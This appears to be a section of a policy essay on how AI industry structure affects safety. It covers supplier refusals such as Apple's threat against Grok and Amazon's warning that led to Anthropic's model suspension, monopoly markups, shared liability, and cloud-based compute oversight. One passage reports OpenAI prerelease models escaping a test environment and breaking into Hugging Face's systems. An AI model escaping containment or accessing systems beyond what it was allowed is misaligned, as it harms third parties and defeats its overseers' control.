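| US government, 2026 | Anthropic | National security, after a warning from Amazon |

Competition or a shortage of capacity influenced the first two cases. On the third, VentureBeat's *Google clamps down on Antigravity malicious usage, cutting off OpenClaw users* quotes a Google engineer who complained of "malicious usage" but described an overloaded service. The decision also blocked one way that a tool linked to OpenAI had used Google's models.

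Apple acted against Grok over harm to the public. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* reports that in January 2026 Apple rejected xAI's first attempt to fix Grok, warned that it might remove the app, and accepted only a later version. Apple's rules already prohibited the images Grok was producing, and the violations were plain to anyone. Apple was also under political pressure. In a letter included in *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, published by Senator Wyden's office, the senators told both companies that inaction would make "a mockery" of their moderation.

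xAI had no easy substitute for the App Store, and Apple risked little revenue by threatening it. A cloud company that suspects a customer's unfinished model is dangerous is in a much harder position, since it would be acting on a private forecast and could lose billions of dollars. Even in Apple's case, MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) notes that users could easily get around some of xAI's changes. The threat altered one feature and did not slow the development of Grok's models.

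The case closest to what AI Impacts has in mind began in June 2026, when Amazon found a way around some of the safeguards on Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took his concerns to senior officials. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials also worried about cyberattacks and unauthorised access from China. The Commerce Department then ordered Anthropic to block every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5.

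Anthropic disabled both models for all customers on 12 June, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* cites a person familiar with the company who said it had been given 90 minutes. Anthropic argued that Amazon had found only a narrow weakness. A later version, Claude Fable 5.2, was publicly available by November.

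Amazon had reasons to keep quiet, because it owns a large stake in Anthropic and sells it computing, but it also had a reason to speak up, because it trains competing models. It told the government rather than refusing to supply Anthropic, and the government could act without losing a customer. A supplier may therefore be more useful for reporting what it knows than for withholding supply. Google trains and runs Gemini in its own data centres, so no outside cloud company has a similar view of Gemini.

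### Markups as a brake

Separate monopolies would slow AI even if none of them cared about safety. In the earlier example of successive monopolists, an integrated company sold 40 units at a price of 60. With five monopolists in a row, as AI Impacts imagines, sales would fall to 2.5 units and the price would rise to 97.5. Combined profit would drop from 1,600 to 194, which would leave much less money for training larger models.

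High prices are a poor safety measure because they reduce harmless and dangerous uses alike. The remaining customers, those willing to pay most, could include a government building weapons or a criminal group planning a profitable attack. The companies would also have less money for safety research. A tax on large training runs could slow development more selectively, and a government could adjust it and spend the proceeds.

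The slowing effect would also be hard to maintain. The five companies would gain about 1,400 in total profit by merging, and fixed fees could achieve much the same without a merger. An authority that wanted to preserve the effect would have to forbid both the merger and the fees, deliberately keeping prices high for everyone who uses AI safely.

### Who sees the danger and who pays for the harm

An integrated company has some safety advantages. A developer that owns its main application can see how people misuse the model, compare this with what it knows about the model's training, and change the model or the application. It may see only part of what users are doing if it sells the model through other companies' applications, and nothing if it releases the weights.

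Each company also has less reason to prevent an accident when more companies share responsibility for it. Suppose a $10 million precaution would lower the chance of a $100 million accident by 20 percentage points, saving $20 million on average. A company that expects to pay for the whole accident will take the precaution. If five companies each expect to pay a fifth, the precaution saves each only $4 million on average, so none will take it alone. They could share the cost under a contract, but only if they know about one another and can agree on who should do what.

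*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) uses an invented hospital to show how hard it can be to trace a fault across several companies' software. One company's software turns doctors' speech into notes, another company stores the notes in patients' records, and a third uses the records to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The speech company releases an update that is better on average but worse at a few medical terms spoken with certain accents. The sepsis predictions get worse, doctors respond more slowly to some very ill patients, and hospitals cancel their contracts with the sepsis company, which may not even know that the speech company exists.

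Hopkins and her co-authors compare three ways of organising the same products.

| Structure | What makes harm easier to correct | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| One company owns the whole chain | It can test all the parts together and release updates in stages | It can hide faults, and the hospital cannot reject one part |
| One company makes all the models; another keeps the records | The records company can notice when a model changes | The hospital may have to give up every model to avoid a bad one |
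| Many independent companies | The hospital can switch, and shared standards are attractive | A new sepsis model may rely on the same faulty notes |

An integrated company is therefore best placed to fix a fault but has less reason to admit it. This comparison rests on a hypothetical case and concerns everyday harms, not catastrophes. Still, it reveals a problem that the five-gatekeeper calculation leaves out. A company can refuse to support a dangerous project only if it knows about the danger, and a company in one layer may know very little about the others.

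Ownership does not make a company bear all the harm its systems cause either. In July 2026, OpenAI's prerelease models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, an incident that Cen and colleagues found in 35 documents. OpenAI controlled both the models and the test, but the breach happened at another company.

### Cloud companies as inspectors

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that governments use cloud companies much as they use banks, which have to identify customers, keep records and block some payments. Cloud companies would protect models from theft, record how much computing each customer uses, check whether large customers follow the rules, and cut off those that don't. Janet Egan and Heim set out the identity checks in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023).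 A provider would have to verify the identity and ultimate owner of any customer using more than a certain amount of computing.

The provider could do some of this without reading the customer's data. It knows how many chips a customer has rented, for how long and how busy they were, so it can estimate how many operations they performed. Heim and colleagues think it could probably also distinguish training from serving users. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations. A B200 running at 40% of its peak speed does 9 × 10^14 operations a second, so 100,000 of them would pass that limit in about 13 days.

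For now, the method can be used to find large projects, but not to determine whether they are dangerous. It does not show what data a customer is training on or whether the customer has run a particular safety test, because that would require access to code and data. Special hardware might one day let customers prove these facts without revealing anything else.

Cloud companies can act more precisely than chip companies. Once Nvidia has sold a chip, it has little control over its use, so export rules have to rely on guesses about future customers. A cloud company can switch off one customer's machines and switch them back on later. It can also keep records of what happened before an accident, which would help with the tracing problem in the hospital example.

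Industry structure has a mixed effect on this kind of supervision. When Anthropic rents computing power from Amazon, an outside company can check Anthropic's reports. But Anthropic also rents from Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, and each sees only the computing it supplies, so a regulator would have to combine their records. Google owns the data centres where it trains Gemini and would have to report on itself. Heim and colleagues therefore want the duties to cover companies that use their own machines, but a regulator would probably need its own inspectors to check those companies' reports.

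These duties could also worsen a competition problem. The FTC's study found that cloud companies already learn a great deal about the developers they compete with, and they would learn more by carrying out inspections. Sending the most sensitive records directly to a regulator would limit what they learn.

### Concentrated power, cartel law and outsiders

A company powerful enough to stop a dangerous project could also stop a harmless one or demand money to let it continue. A single merged model developer would be even harder to control, because no competitor could expose its mistakes or serve the customers it turned away. Government orders have more democratic authority, but the 90-minute deadline in the Fable 5 order gave Anthropic little chance to challenge the evidence first.

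A supplier can usually refuse a customer on its own, but competition law discourages competitors from agreeing to refuse together. Competitors that agree to limit what they produce risk prosecution as a cartel, and good intentions may not protect them. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's defence that its ban on competitive bidding kept buildings safe. A government could remove this obstacle by ordering a pause itself or by exempting a narrow safety agreement, and neither would require a merger.

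Merging the leading developers could also encourage new competitors. In 2015, Google owned DeepMind, the strongest AI laboratory at the time. Musk, Altman and others founded OpenAI that year, partly because they did not want Google to control advanced AI. If a merged company earned high profits and kept to a cautious schedule, investors would have good reason to fund a competitor.

A refusal by an American supplier also has no direct effect on developers that don't depend on that supplier, such as Huawei or companies that build on open-weight models they have already downloaded. If such developers were nine months behind, stopping all the leaders would gain roughly nine months before one of them caught up. The delay could be longer, because followers often learn from the leaders' models and would have to work out the next steps themselves.

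Cloud supervision has a similar limit, since developers can move to countries with weaker rules unless those countries join the scheme. They would find it harder to replace the most advanced chips. Even Huawei's chip manufacturer lacks ASML's best machines, so controls on lithography also affect developers that no American cloud company serves. But these controls take years to have their effect, and they restrict every use of the chips, including harmless ones.
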